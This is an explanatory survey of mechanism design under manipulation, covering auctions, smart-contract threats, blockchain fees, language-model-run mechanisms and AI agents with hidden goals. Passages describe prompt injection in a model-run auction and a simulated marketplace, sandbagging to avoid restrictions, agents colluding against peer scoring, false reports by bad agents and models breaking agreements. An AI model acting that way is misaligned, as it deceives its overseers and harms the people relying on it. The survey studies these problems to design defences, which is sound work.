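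If the distribution of bidders' values has a long tail of huge values, cheating can be profitable however large the fine. In Ferreira and Weinberg's example, a single bidder's value exceeds x with probability 1/x, so every price above 1 yields the same expected revenue of 1. Suppose the fine is 100 and the operator plants ten fake bids, starting at 10,000, each a hundred times the last. When the real bid arrives, the operator reveals the fakes below it and hides those above it. If the real bid is below all the fakes, the operator reveals them all and makes no sale. Each fake adds about 1 to expected revenue, as if it were a separate minimum price, and the fines cost at most 0.1 on average because the operator pays them at most once in 10,000 auctions. Cheating therefore earns about 9.8 instead of 1. This is an extreme case. If the operator knows an upper limit on what anyone could value the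 item at, a fine just above that limit always deters cheating.

When messages are private, the operator can also hide A and B from each other, ask A to reveal first, and then commit to a fake bid in B's auction that depends on A's real one. In *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast*, Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni (2023) prevent this by having everyone post messages to a channel that the operator cannot censor, such as a *blockchain*, a public record kept by many computers. This makes the auction credible for many long-tailed distributions where the private version is not, though not for all.

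Ganesh and Zhang extend the public version to sales of several identical units and prove that the same deposits still deter cheating, even though the operator has more ways to cheat. For instance, it can announce one more unit than it has, as long as one of its own fake bids wins the extra unit.

None of these designs requires the operator to prove who the bidders are, because they already allow for fake ones. But they are slightly weaker than strategyproof. Truthful bidding is best if the other bidders go on to reveal their bids, and Ferreira and Weinberg point out that a rival who behaves strangely could break this. A program might commit to an enormous bid and then reveal it unless another bidder sends one particular commitment. That bidder would do better to send that commitment than an honest one. A human is unlikely to bid like this, but a program that does so is easy to write.

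### Bidders that bind themselves first

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that can hold and transfer money and runs exactly as written. If bidders can publish such programs before an auction, and the programs can read one another, a bidder can commit to a strategy that depends on the others' commitments.

Suppose only A and B bid in a second-price auction, with values of 10 and 7, and B publishes its contract first. The contract commits B to bid 0 if A's contract commits A to pay B 9, and to bid 9.99 otherwise.

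| | A gains | B gains | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| A refuses | 0.01 | 0 | 9.99 |
| A pays B 9 | 1 | 9 | 0 |

A is better off paying than refusing, but worse off than in an ordinary auction. If B had asked for only 5, both bidders would have gained at the seller's expense. The code makes both the threat and the promise binding, so B must carry out the threat if A refuses and cannot take the money and bid anyway. The example assumes that B knows A's value and moves first. If A had already published a contract that bids 10 and never pays anyone, B's threat would have achieved nothing.

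*Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024), which concerns profits from controlling the order of blockchain transactions, describes a similar contract for competing vendors. One vendor threatens to give its product away if any rival charges less than the full price. If no rival does, the vendor also charges the full price, unless the buyer commits to buying from it and makes a side payment equal to that price. In equilibrium everyone complies, and the vendor that made the threat takes all the gains.

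*Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) shows that bidders can do this without paying one another. The attack is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 model of a firm that commits before its rival. It needs at least three bidders because it uses a spare item as the reward for cooperating.

Suppose A, B and C each want one of two identical items, which they value at 10, 7 and 4. Normally A and B win and pay 4 each. A publishes a contract that bids two cents if the others' contracts bid one cent each, and bids normally otherwise. If B and C cooperate, A is sure of one item and they have equal chances of the second. B's expected gain rises from 3 to about 3.5, C's from 0 to about 2 and A's from 6 to about 10. The seller receives a few cents instead of 8, and half the time the second item goes to C, who values it less than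 B does. If C's value were 3, B would refuse, because B would gain 4 in the ordinary auction, more than the contract offers.

With more bidders, the leader can also promise free items to those with the highest values, who would otherwise refuse the lottery. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that when values are spread evenly and there are many bidders and items, the attack almost always works if bidders outnumber items by less than 53%. The attack works under first-price and second-price rules. It assumes that bidders can estimate one another's values and are willing to gamble, but cautious bidders may prefer to pay.

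Checking a mechanism for such attacks is hard. In *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023), Landis and Schwartzbach compare two published smart contracts for online sales that do nearly the same job. One is immune, but in the other a seller can use its own contract to force a buyer who has received the goods to reject the delivery and lose a deposit. An efficient test exists for two-player games in which each player sees every earlier move, but the general problem is computationally intractable.

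### Side deals with the operator

On many blockchains, users bid to have their transactions included in the next *block*, which has limited room. A *miner* assembles the block and so acts as the auction's operator. Besides faking bids, the miner can make a private deal with a user. In the second-price auction, the miner could pay B a little to raise B's bid from 7 to 9.99. This costs B nothing and makes A pay 2.99 more.

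Chung and Shi proved in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2021) that no useful fee mechanism avoids this problem when blocks are finite. If users always do best by bidding their true value, and no miner can profit from a deal with even one user, the mechanism cannot include any transactions, even if it uses randomness.

*Bayesian Mechanism Design for Blockchain Transaction Fee Allocation* (2022) sketches a part of the argument that is short when chance plays no role. In a truthful mechanism, a user gets a place by bidding above some threshold. If the miner earned more whenever that user got in, a user whose value was just below the threshold would lose almost nothing by bidding just above it, and the miner could more than make up the loss. If the miner earned less, the two would have a reason to lower the user's bid. The miner's revenue therefore cannot depend on any one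 user's bid, so it stays the same if all the bids are lowered to zero one at a time. When every bid is zero there is nothing to collect, so the revenue must have been zero at the original bids too.

The mechanism could still charge users and destroy, or "burn", the money, as Ethereum does with part of its fee. But suppose a block has room for one transaction, and the winner pays the second-highest bid, which is burned. The miner could leave out B's bid, which would lower A's price from 7 to 4, and share the saving with A.

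Weaker requirements make more mechanisms possible. Wu, Shi and Chung (2023), in *Maximizing Miner Revenue in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, show that if enough users are sure to be honest, the miner can earn close to the maximum possible revenue. *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2025) studies a different requirement, that the miner have no incentive to demand extra payments privately. One way to meet it is to post a price p and burn φ(p) of each payment.

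If users' values are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and the posted price is 7, the mechanism burns 4 of each payment and the miner keeps 3. A miner who secretly demanded a total of q from each user would expect to earn (q − 4)(1 − q/10) per user, which is largest at q = 7, so it has no reason to ask for more than the posted price. But a user with a value of 5 could still agree to pay 7 and get a private refund from the miner. Together they would gain 1, because the user's value is 5 and only 4 is burned.

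### Agents that write their own contracts

The power that lets B threaten A can also let two strangers trade. Suppose a computing job is worth 10 to A and costs B 4, and they agree on a price of 7. If A pays first, B can keep the money without doing the job, and if B works first, A can refuse to pay. Without a court or a reputation to protect, they may not trade, and would lose a combined gain of 6. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a remedy in which A deposits the 7 in a smart contract, which releases it to B when B submits a cryptographic proof that the job is done.

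The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded Samuele Marro, Angelo Huang and Emanuele La Malfa to study whether language-model agents can draw up such agreements themselves. In an ARIA interview, *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro reports that two agents that did not trust each other could negotiate a useful contract, write it as code and have a blockchain enforce it. Marro says that agents can do in seconds what might take people months. The interview gives no success rates, model names or comparison with agents without contracts, so it shows that the process can work but not how often.

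Benchmarks from 2026 suggest that agents need enforcement, but also that they negotiate bad contracts, which enforcement would lock in. According to *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language models broke agreements when doing so benefited them. They were more reliable when the prompt forbade this or when they had repeated dealings to protect, but they often lost much of the deal's value as a result. They also negotiated worse contracts than a simple rule that concedes gradually, and left out contingencies that they could have written in plain language. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tested contracts ranging from formal to natural language, and found that agents performed poorly when the parties' positions were unequal.

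A binding commitment in code also locks in bad code. In *Light and Shadows of Smart Contract Development with LLMs*, Napoli, Romani and colleagues found serious vulnerabilities in every smart contract their language models generated, and performance dropped as the legal agreements grew more complex. Newer models may write safer code, but people make costly mistakes too. In 2016 an attacker drained about $60 million from The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract. Formal verification can prove that code matches its specification, but as Landis and Schwartzbach note, it does not necessarily account for how other contracts might change the parties' incentives.

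### Does the power to commit help or harm?

The answer depends largely on who loses from the commitment. In the computing job, both parties agree to the contract and gain from it. Operators' deposits also protect the bidders who rely on them. In the auction attacks, the loss falls on a seller who never agreed to anything, or on a bidder who agreed under threat. *Scaling Trust* (2026) sets out a funding programme from ARIA, which hopes that cheap contracts will allow tiny deals that nobody would negotiate today, such as a delivery van paying residents a few pence for its fumes. Such a scheme would give residents a say, but also a reason to publish threats against the van.

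Theorems prove that enforceable contracts can do harm when bidders know one another's values, while the evidence for their benefits comes from a demonstration and from benchmarks in which agents without enforcement did badly. Such contracts look worth having for trade between two parties, where the alternative is often no deal, provided that code can check whether each side has done its part. They are riskier in auctions, because the seller depends on bidders competing and contracts give bidders a reliable way to stop competing.

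An auction designer could forbid bidders from publishing their code, but the ban would be hard to enforce because an attacker wants its rivals to read the threat. A minimum price is more reliable. If the seller in the two-bidder auction refuses to accept less than 6, B's contract can cost the seller at most 1, although B can still use threats to extract most of the remaining 4 from A.

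## Reports and rules in natural language

Every proof so far assumes that the designer has fixed which messages participants can send. In Novikov's general definition, a mechanism is a set of permitted messages for each participant and a function that turns the messages into an outcome. In a sealed-bid auction, the permitted messages are numbers. If participants write their reports in ordinary language and a language model turns those reports into an outcome, any text is a permitted message and the model is the function.

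Suppose A, B and C describe their bids in the second-price auction in prose, and a model reads their messages together and announces the winner and the price. If B's message tells the model to disregard the other bids and the model complies, B gets the item for free. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*, and in this auction it is another action B can profitably take.

The proof of strategyproofness no longer applies, because B's message can change the price that B faces. A message can influence the model even without an instruction, since invented credentials can also change how a model judges an offer.

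The rules may also be in prose, possibly written by a language model. The model that applies them can then make different decisions under two wordings with the same meaning, just as models bid differently when an auction's rules were reworded.

### Letting the model decide

Designers consider free text because fixed formats can leave out useful information. Suppose a product will work only if two suppliers choose the same standard, and each supplier is equally likely to choose either of two standards. An engineer who knows only the first supplier's choice still puts the chance of success at 50%, so they have no reason to trade in a prediction market whose price already implies 50%. In a written report, the engineer can state what the first supplier chose, and a reader can combine this with a report about the second supplier.

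Nicolas Della Penna's *Natural Language Mechanisms via Self-Resolution with Foundation Models* (2024) proposes mechanisms in which participants report in their own words, and a language model chooses the outcome and sets everyone's payment. One example has six participants and the same structure as the two-supplier example. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if the model represents the world well enough to choose good outcomes, and if the participants' information overlaps so much that the others' reports reveal what any one of them knows. Even then, honesty is a participant's best strategy only if the others are honest, so the mechanisms are not strategyproof.

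In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) identifies a weakness in this design. The same model reads a report, acts on it and decides what it was worth, so a participant can earn more by influencing the model instead of giving better information.

Another problem is that overlapping information can weaken the incentive to report honestly. Suppose three people observe each supplier, each person is right 80% of the time, and the model takes a majority vote on each supplier's choice. Payments range from 0 to 100 and depend only on the group's answer and the truth. By Della Penna's formula, honesty then earns on average at most 32 more than lying, because one report often leaves the majority unchanged. With eleven observers per supplier, the limit falls below 3. If the operator instead pays each person for agreeing with the majority of the *other* people who observed the same supplier,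 honesty earns 36 more than lying when there are three observers and 58 more when there are eleven. However, the observers could then agree to tell the same lie.

### Separating the decision from the payment

Della Penna's remedy, *settlement factorization*, lets a report influence the decision but not the evaluation that determines what the report's author is paid. For example, if a company asks contractors for plans to move its computer systems, a contractor's plan can influence the company's decision but not the evaluation that sets that contractor's payment.

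1. A reader converts each report into a standard record of claims, forecasts and sources.
2. The company chooses a contractor using all the records, including the winner's own.
3. A separate process evaluates each contractor's report using evidence that the contractor did not write, such as hidden tests or a later audit.
4. The company pays according to this evaluation and bases its written explanation on the recorded decision and evidence.

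In practice, some influence may leak through, for example if the evaluator sees a badly redacted copy of the report. Della Penna proves that honest reporting remains an equilibrium if

m > D + 2Lε

Here m is the smallest payment advantage an honest report would have over a dishonest one if the evaluation were fully independent. D is the most a participant could gain from steering the decision itself, for instance by winning the contract. L is the gap between the highest and lowest possible payments. The leakage, ε, is the largest possible difference between the probability of any evaluation result and its probability under independent evaluation. The 2 appears because leakage can both lower the payment for an honest report and raise the payment for a dishonest one.

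Suppose payments range from 0 to 100, m is 30 and D is 10. The guarantee holds as long as ε is below 0.1, or ten percentage points. If ε is 0.2, the guarantee no longer applies. Raising all the payments can outweigh a participant's interest in the decision, but it doesn't restore the guarantee, because m and L grow in proportion. Random audits do restore it if the company uses the fully independent evaluation in more than half of cases and nobody can predict which, because ε then falls below 0.1.

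The result assumes that reports influence the decision only through the standard records, that the other participants report honestly, and that the payment formula itself rewards honesty. Rewarding honesty is difficult if the company sees only the chosen contractor's work, because the reports then determine which results anyone observes. Evidence about a contractor must also come from somebody else. If one user controls two contractors, the second can vouch for the first. Della Penna does not solve the problem of collusion either.

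### Auctioning the words of an advertisement

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) studies auctions in which the outcome is a text. In its example, a fictitious airline and resort share one advertisement for a holiday in Hawaii.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) and then drawing one according to those probabilities. In the *token auction*, each advertiser supplies a model and a single bid. At each step, the operator averages the models' probabilities, weighted by the bids, and draws the next token from the result. If the airline's model gives the token "fly" a probability of 0.8, the resort's gives it 0.2, and the two bid equally, the operator draws "fly" with probability 0.5.

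A standard auction would require the airline to put a value on every possible mixture of probabilities, but its language model supplies only the airline's favourite mixture. The token auction therefore uses a much weaker ordering. An advertiser prefers one mixture to another if, for every token, the first mixture's probability is at least as close to the favourite's and on the same side of it. If the favourite gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, then 0.7 and 0.3 is better than 0.8 and 0.2, but the ordering does not rank 0.8 and 0.2 against 0.5 and 0.5.

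Dütting and colleagues want an auction to have two properties. An advertiser should pay more if and only if it gets a better mixture, and rivals' bids should not change which of its own bids gives it the better mixture. They prove that any auction with both properties is equivalent to one in which a higher bid never moves the mixture away from the advertiser's favourite. The weighted average meets this condition, but averaging the logarithms of the probabilities does not, because when two advertisers both want a token to have probability 0.5, the mixture can give it 5/9.

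The weak ordering is also enough to define a second-price payment. Suppose the operator draws a number between 0 and 1 and uses "fly" if the number is below that token's probability. If the resort bids 1 and the number is 0.4, the airline gets "fly" with any bid above 0.5, so it pays 0.5. If the number is 0.1, "fly" appears even if the airline bids nothing, so the airline pays nothing.

These guarantees cover bids but not the models behind them. The auction assumes that the operator has each advertiser's real model, and Dütting and colleagues think it implausible that advertisers could benefit from misrepresenting their models. For a single token, though, an advertiser can gain by exaggerating. If the airline submits a model that always chooses "fly" and cuts its bid from 1 to 0.6, "fly" still appears half the time, but the airline's average payment falls by about a third. Planning such distortions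 across a whole text would be harder. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) raises the practical objection that bidding on each token takes more communication than bidding on a finished text.

### Manipulation in a simulated marketplace

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested how language models handle text from businesses trying to sell to them. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, simulated markets for restaurants and contractors. Customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The markets had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

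In the manipulation tests, some businesses' descriptions included false credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or injected instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the stronger injection in the restaurant market. When customers used GPT-4o or the small open models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, injections often diverted all payments to the manipulative businesses. False credentials and reviews also worked well on the two open models.

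Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60–100% of the time. GPT-4.1, the least biased, chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time in the contractor market. Sonnet 4.5 was the best at resisting manipulative text but still took the first offer every time in some conditions. A business could therefore gain more from replying quickly than from improving its price or quality. The timing of a reply is another action that a proof about reported types does not cover.

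In the larger restaurant market, when a search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and newer models may do better on all these tests.

An operator could remove the advantage of speed by holding offers until a deadline and delivering them together. The stronger models showed little preference for businesses at the top of a search list, which suggests that this might work, but Bansal and colleagues did not test it.

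### False reports against competitors

Some mechanisms rely on participants to report one another's misconduct. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulates such reporting in three settings: marketing on social media, competition between chatbots, and fishing in a shared lake. Half the agents in each simulation were good and half were bad. The researchers made one kind of bad agent by training a model on unrelated bad advice and insecure code. They made three other kinds with prompts, which ranged from telling agents to win at all costs to telling them to abuse the reporting system. They ran each setting eight times, for 15 rounds each time.

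At first, any report removed its target from the market. In the social media and chatbot settings, the trained bad agents filed many false reports, although nobody had trained or told them to. Good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the trained bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Removing an agent that overfished left more fish for the others, so an accurate report also benefited the agent that filed it.

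Ye and Steinhardt then compared this rule with four alternatives. The scores below measure how well each rule removes bad agents while sparing good ones. Higher is better, and random removal scores 1. The first three columns of scores are for the trained bad agents, and the last gives the lowest score across the twelve combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

| Rule | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest of 12 |
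|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove anyone whose report fails | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Weight reports by reputation, then check | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| The same, with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Removing agents whose reports failed the check punished good agents for honest mistakes. The reputation rules are more forgiving. Each report counts in proportion to the reporter's reputation, and the operator checks the accused agent once the reports against it add up to 2/3. In the escalating version,

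reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

where v is the number of valid reports an agent has filed, f is the number of false ones, and k sets the severity of the penalty. A new agent starts at 2/3, so its first report triggers a check. If k is 3, one false report cuts its reputation to 1/3 and a second cuts it to 1/6. Without escalation, an agent could keep a stable reputation by mixing true and false reports.

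The escalating rule came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. But it assumes that agents keep their identities. An agent with a reputation of 1/6 would do better to open a new account and start again at 2/3, and the simulations did not include newcomers. The checker is a small language model, and Ye and Steinhardt did not test attacks aimed directly at it.

### Choosing a defence

Structured inputs are the strongest defence when a participant's type fits into a form. The operator can also accept prose if it separates reading the messages from applying the rule. In the auction, a fresh copy of the model could read each message without seeing the others and be able to output only a number. Ordinary code would then apply the second-price rule to the three numbers. Whatever B writes becomes a number, and the original proof covers every number B could report. If the model reads honest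 bids correctly, an injection therefore achieves no more than a false bid. Della Penna compares the standard records in settlement factorization to security designs that isolate untrusted text in a similar way.

A form is less useful when the operator wants ideas, or facts whose importance it can't anticipate, such as the engineer's knowledge of one supplier. Independent settlement suits these tasks better, provided outside evidence eventually becomes available. But it protects payments more than decisions, because a persuasive but misleading report can still win the contract. The payments deter such a report only if they outweigh what the contract is worth to the report's author.

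Better readers are useful when neither of these defences is practical, and the marketplace results show how much models differ. But experiments cover only the attacks that researchers thought to try. Testing can show that a report influences its evaluator, but Della Penna points out that when there are many possible evaluations, no feasible number of tests can show that the influence is small. To guarantee that the influence is small, the designer has to restrict what the evaluator sees or add random noise to its verdicts, and noise also weakens the reward for honesty.

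## Agents with unknown goals and abilities

In an auction, the designer knows that bidders would rather pay less, and the operator hands the item to the winner. An AI agent that manages a company's servers is harder to plan for because its training may have given it goals that nobody intended, its abilities may be unclear, and it, not the operator, carries out the decision. Economists call the problem of hidden information *adverse selection* and the problem of hidden action *moral hazard*. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that both arise even when one AI agent delegates tasks to others.

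Bergemann and colleagues put both problems into one model. An agent's type has four parts:

- the actions it can carry out
- its payoff from each action in each state of the world
- its beliefs about that state
- the information it will receive before it acts

The agent reports a type, receives a recommendation, observes its information and then acts. The designer can prohibit any action or attach a reward to it. The report can be a test score, a command submitted for approval or a record from a trial period.

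Only an agent that can break into computers can pass a hacking test, but it can also fail on purpose. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont introduced this kind of *partial verification* in 1986. Deliberate underperformance is called *sandbagging*, and Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models did it after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. A model can also sandbag without planning to. If developers retrain every model they catch misbehaving, the remaining models will include those that misbehave only when nobody is checking.

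### Securing honesty and obedience together

The revelation principle still holds, with two changes. More capable agents must be able to send every message that less capable agents can, so that any lie in the direct mechanism was already possible in the original one. The operator also can't act on the agent's behalf, so the direct mechanism has to make it worthwhile for the agent both to report honestly and to follow the recommendation.

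Checking these separately is not enough. Suppose a company wants an agent only to read a database, but some agents can also write to it. Reading is worth 1 to the agent and writing is worth 5. The company blocks writing for agents that admit they can do it, and doesn't bother for the rest. An agent that can write then gets these payoffs:

| | Reads, as recommended | Tries to write |
|---|---|---|
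| Admits it can write | 1 | 0 |
| Claims it can only read | 1 | 5 |

An agent gains nothing by lying and then obeying, or by reporting honestly and then disobeying, but it gains 4 by lying and then disobeying. The designer can prevent this by blocking writing after either report. The block does no harm, because an agent that truly can't write loses nothing. In general, the designer can prohibit every action that it would never recommend after a given report.

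### Which behaviour rewards can produce

Suppose an agent tests a software update and should release it only if the test succeeds. The company sees whether the agent releases the update but not the test result. Releasing a good update is worth 5 to the agent, releasing a bad one is worth 3, and holding either back is worth 0. A reward of 4 for holding back makes the agent release good updates and hold back bad ones. But if releasing a bad update is worth 8 to the agent, the reward must be at least 8 to stop it, and the agent will then hold back good updates too.

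The general test is whether swapping the assigned actions would raise the agent's total payoff. In the second case, the assigned actions give 5 + 0 = 5 and the swapped ones give 0 + 8 = 8, so no reward for the action alone can work. For two test results s₁ and s₂ with assigned actions a₁ and a₂, the condition is

U(a₁, s₁) + U(a₂, s₂) ≥ U(a₂, s₁) + U(a₁, s₂)

where U is the agent's expected payoff before rewards. The same must hold for longer cycles of swaps.

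*Nested cyclical monotonicity* applies this test twice, once to the actions that follow each report and once to the reports themselves. The test for reports exchanges whole packages of permissions and rewards between types. Because each type is assumed to use its new package as it likes, the test catches an agent that lies and then disobeys.

Suppose internet access is worth 2 to a cautious agent and 6 to a reckless one, and the company wants only the cautious agent to have it. The reckless agent needs at least 6 in compensation for giving up access, but the cautious agent would claim to be reckless for that much, so the plan fails if each can imitate the other. If the reckless agent is also more capable, the company can offer the 6 only to agents that pass a hard test and give up access. The cautious agent can't pass, so it can't get the 6 by imitating the reckless one. Hidden ability is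 therefore easier to deal with than hidden goals, provided the designer has a reward that the agent values.

### When testing helps

Often the designer can only grant or refuse permissions. Bergemann and colleagues study this case with a simple model. Suppose a company uses an agent to handle a repair, and the right amount to spend is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent learns the right amount but prefers to spend more by a fixed bias b. It can't spend more than its ability c allows, and the company can set a lower cap. The company's loss is the square of the difference between the amount spent and the right amount.

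If the company knows b and c, the best cap is the lower of 1 − b and c. A cap of k binds when the right amount is between k − b and 1. The company wants k to be the midpoint of that range, which gives k = 1 − b. The table applies the formula to two agents under two of the paper's assumptions about bias.

| | Agent with ability 0.8 | Agent with ability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Abler agents are more biased | bias 0.22, cap 0.78 | bias 0.30, cap 0.70 |
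| Abler agents are less biased | bias 0.18, cap 0.80 | bias 0.10, cap 0.90 |

In the second row, the more capable agent gets more freedom by demonstrating its ability, which the weaker agent can't do, so the company does as well as if it had known both types from the start. In the first row, the more capable agent would deliberately fail the test to get the looser cap. Testing therefore gains the company nothing, and its best policy is to set one cap for both agents, about 0.74 if the two types are equally likely. If bias first rises and then falls with ability, the best policy sets one cap for some agents and gives the most capable ones more freedom.

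So the value of capability tests for screening agents depends on whether more capable systems are better aligned, which is disputed. The negative result also depends on the ban on rewards, because if the company could reward high scores, it could compensate the more capable agent for its tighter cap.

A biased agent may still be worth using. Without an agent, the company's best fixed choice is to spend 0.5, which gives an average loss of 0.083. An agent with a bias of 0.3 and no cap does slightly worse, at 0.09, but a cap of 0.7 cuts the loss to 0.054. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly concludes, in a different model, that delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment, but that a capable, misaligned agent can still be better than an aligned one with less reach.

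The model assumes that the designer can list every possible action, even if it doesn't know which ones the agent can carry out. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, raises the problem of what to do without such a list. In 2015 Gabriel Carroll showed that paying an agent a fixed share of the results is optimal when its options are unknown, but his proof assumes that the agent can't take actions that could do severe harm, such as sabotage. The model also covers only one round. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) extends the analysis to agents whose current behaviour changes the rules they face later.

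### Scoring agents against one another

A designer that can't check an agent's report can sometimes compare it with other agents' reports. In 1988 Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that if bidders' values are correlated, a seller can add to each bidder's payment a side bet on the other bids. A bidder's own value affects what it expects others to bid, so the right side bet is attractive only to a bidder who reports truthfully.

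Bergemann and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents. In their example, which we can read as two agents reviewing a software update, a sound update looks fine to both. A faulty one looks fine to one agent, chosen at random, and faulty to the other. Half of all updates are sound. The company wants approval only when both see no fault, but each agent always prefers to approve. An agent that sees no fault puts the chance that the other agrees at 2/3, while an agent that sees a fault is certain that the other saw none. Each agent's score depends on both reports:

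| Agent's report | Other reports no fault | Other reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Fault | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that sees no fault expects a score of 5/9 for telling the truth and 1/3 for lying. An agent that sees a fault expects 1 for telling the truth and 7/9 for lying. The company also cancels the agents' gain from approving and prohibits any action other than the recommended one. With large enough scores, the same method can produce any behaviour the agents can carry out, whatever their goals.

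This result depends heavily on its premises. Any two types of agent must hold different beliefs about the other agents. If an aligned and a misaligned agent expect the same of their peers, no score can separate them. If their beliefs differ only slightly, the rewards must be very large. The reward scale needed to guarantee honesty is M/δ, where M is the most an agent could otherwise gain by lying about its goals and δ is the squared distance between the beliefs. In the example, δ is 2/9, so the scale is 4.5 times M. If the beliefs were 66% and 67% instead, it would be 5,000 times M.

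The designer must also know what each type believes. Suppose an agent that sees no fault is actually 90% sure that the other agrees. Its expected score is 0.71 if it tells the truth and 0.80 if it reports a fault, so it gains by lying. Bergemann and colleagues cite 2026 experiments by Qiu and colleagues, in which an expert model estimates these probabilities instead.

Rewards must also be free and unlimited. This is most plausible in training, where a reward is just a number. A deployed agent may not care about such numbers, and if the reward is money for its user, somebody has to pay it.

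Even if all this holds, honesty is not the only equilibrium. In the example, another equilibrium is for one agent to always report a fault and the other to never report one, whatever they see. The company then approves nothing. If both agents agree never to report a fault, each averages 7/9 rather than the 2/3 it gets from honesty, and the company approves everything. Each could gain by breaking that agreement, but they could use code to make it binding.

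A designer can also let a weaker, more trusted agent supervise a stronger one, but the supervisor may be biased too. Suppose the supervisor prefers to overspend by 0.1 and can see the stronger agent's bias, which is 0.3 in 5% of cases and zero otherwise. If the supervisor can only approve or reject the stronger agent, the company's average loss is 0.0045. If it can set the stronger agent's rewards freely, it steers spending towards its own preference and the loss rises to 0.01. But if the stronger agent is biased half the time, free control over rewards is better, because the loss is still 0.01, while approving or rejecting gives a loss of 0.045.

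### Providers that substitute cheaper models

Firms that sell access to language models can also hide their abilities and actions. A provider may advertise a large model and secretly run a smaller one, or pad its answers when customers pay by the token. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* finds that software tests can't reliably detect when a provider has substituted another model. Statistical tests on the text need many queries and miss subtle changes. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that charging by the token also gives providers a reason to misstate how many tokens a text contains. Charging by the character removes that incentive, because customers can count characters, but it doesn't stop padding or substitution.

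*Pay for The Second-Best Service* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses competition instead of detection. Suppose a customer gains 10 cents per query, after payment, from honest service by the best provider, and 7 cents from honest service by the runner-up. The best provider can lower its quality until the customer gains just over 7 cents, and keep the savings. Cao and colleagues prove that no approximately strategyproof mechanism can guarantee the customer any fixed fraction of the 3-cent gap, because a provider that is far ahead can imitate one that is barely ahead. To prevent this, the customer would have to promise more queries for each improvement in quality, and would eventually promise more queries than it has.

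Their mechanism secures roughly the 7 cents:

1. The customer sends each provider a batch of test queries, about 4,000 each if there are a million in total.
2. The best performer gets most of the remaining queries, as long as its average service stays close to the runner-up's test result.
3. All the providers then receive some unchecked queries, on which the customer expects them to run their cheapest model and bill for the maximum length. Their number depends on earlier behaviour, which makes honesty worthwhile during the test.

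The customer knowingly accepts bad service on a small share of queries to get decent service on the rest. In simulations with real prices and a million queries, the best provider earned most by following this plan. The customer then gained about a quarter less from that provider than if the provider had always been honest.

The guarantee assumes that providers know how good the models are and don't collude. The best provider and the runner-up have a strong reason to collude, because a worse test result from the runner-up lowers the standard that the best provider must meet. A firm that secretly owns both could lower the runner-up's result without needing an agreement.

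### Insuring agents' actions

Insurers face similar problems when they cover damage caused by AI agents. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) studies contracts that charge a firm for each risky action its agent takes, and lists five ways a firm can cheat. It can split an action into smaller ones, choose the agent's fallback action after seeing the price, spread actions across accounts, use a model whose commands often fail before the insurer can price them, or declare one model and run another.

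Suppose a firm's agent issues $1,000 in refunds, and the insurer charges the firm 50% of everything above $100 per account. If the firm splits the refunds evenly across ten accounts, it pays nothing. Under Chen's contract, the insurer instead adds up the refunds from all accounts under common control and charges $500, but this works only if the insurer can tell who controls each account.

If the insurer treats a failed command as a safe outcome and charges nothing for it, a firm may prefer a broken model. Kimi-K2.5 produced invalid commands about 36% of the time in one of Chen's tests. In one calculation, a working model costs the firm $5,782 per step, because the insurer's charge far exceeds the value of the work, while a model that always fails costs it $500. A fee for each failure can make the working model the less expensive choice.

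To stop a firm from declaring the wrong model, the contract needs

penalty ≥ (gain from misreporting) / (probability of detection)

If the charge on the $1,000 is $500 for a reliable model and $700 for an unreliable one, a firm with an unreliable model gains $200 by claiming it is reliable. To cancel that gain, the expected penalty must be at least $200. This requires a penalty of at least $667 if the chance of detection is 30%, and at least $20,000 if it is 1%. If detection is impossible, no penalty is enough. Substituted models are hard to detect, and this is therefore a problem for insurers as well as customers.

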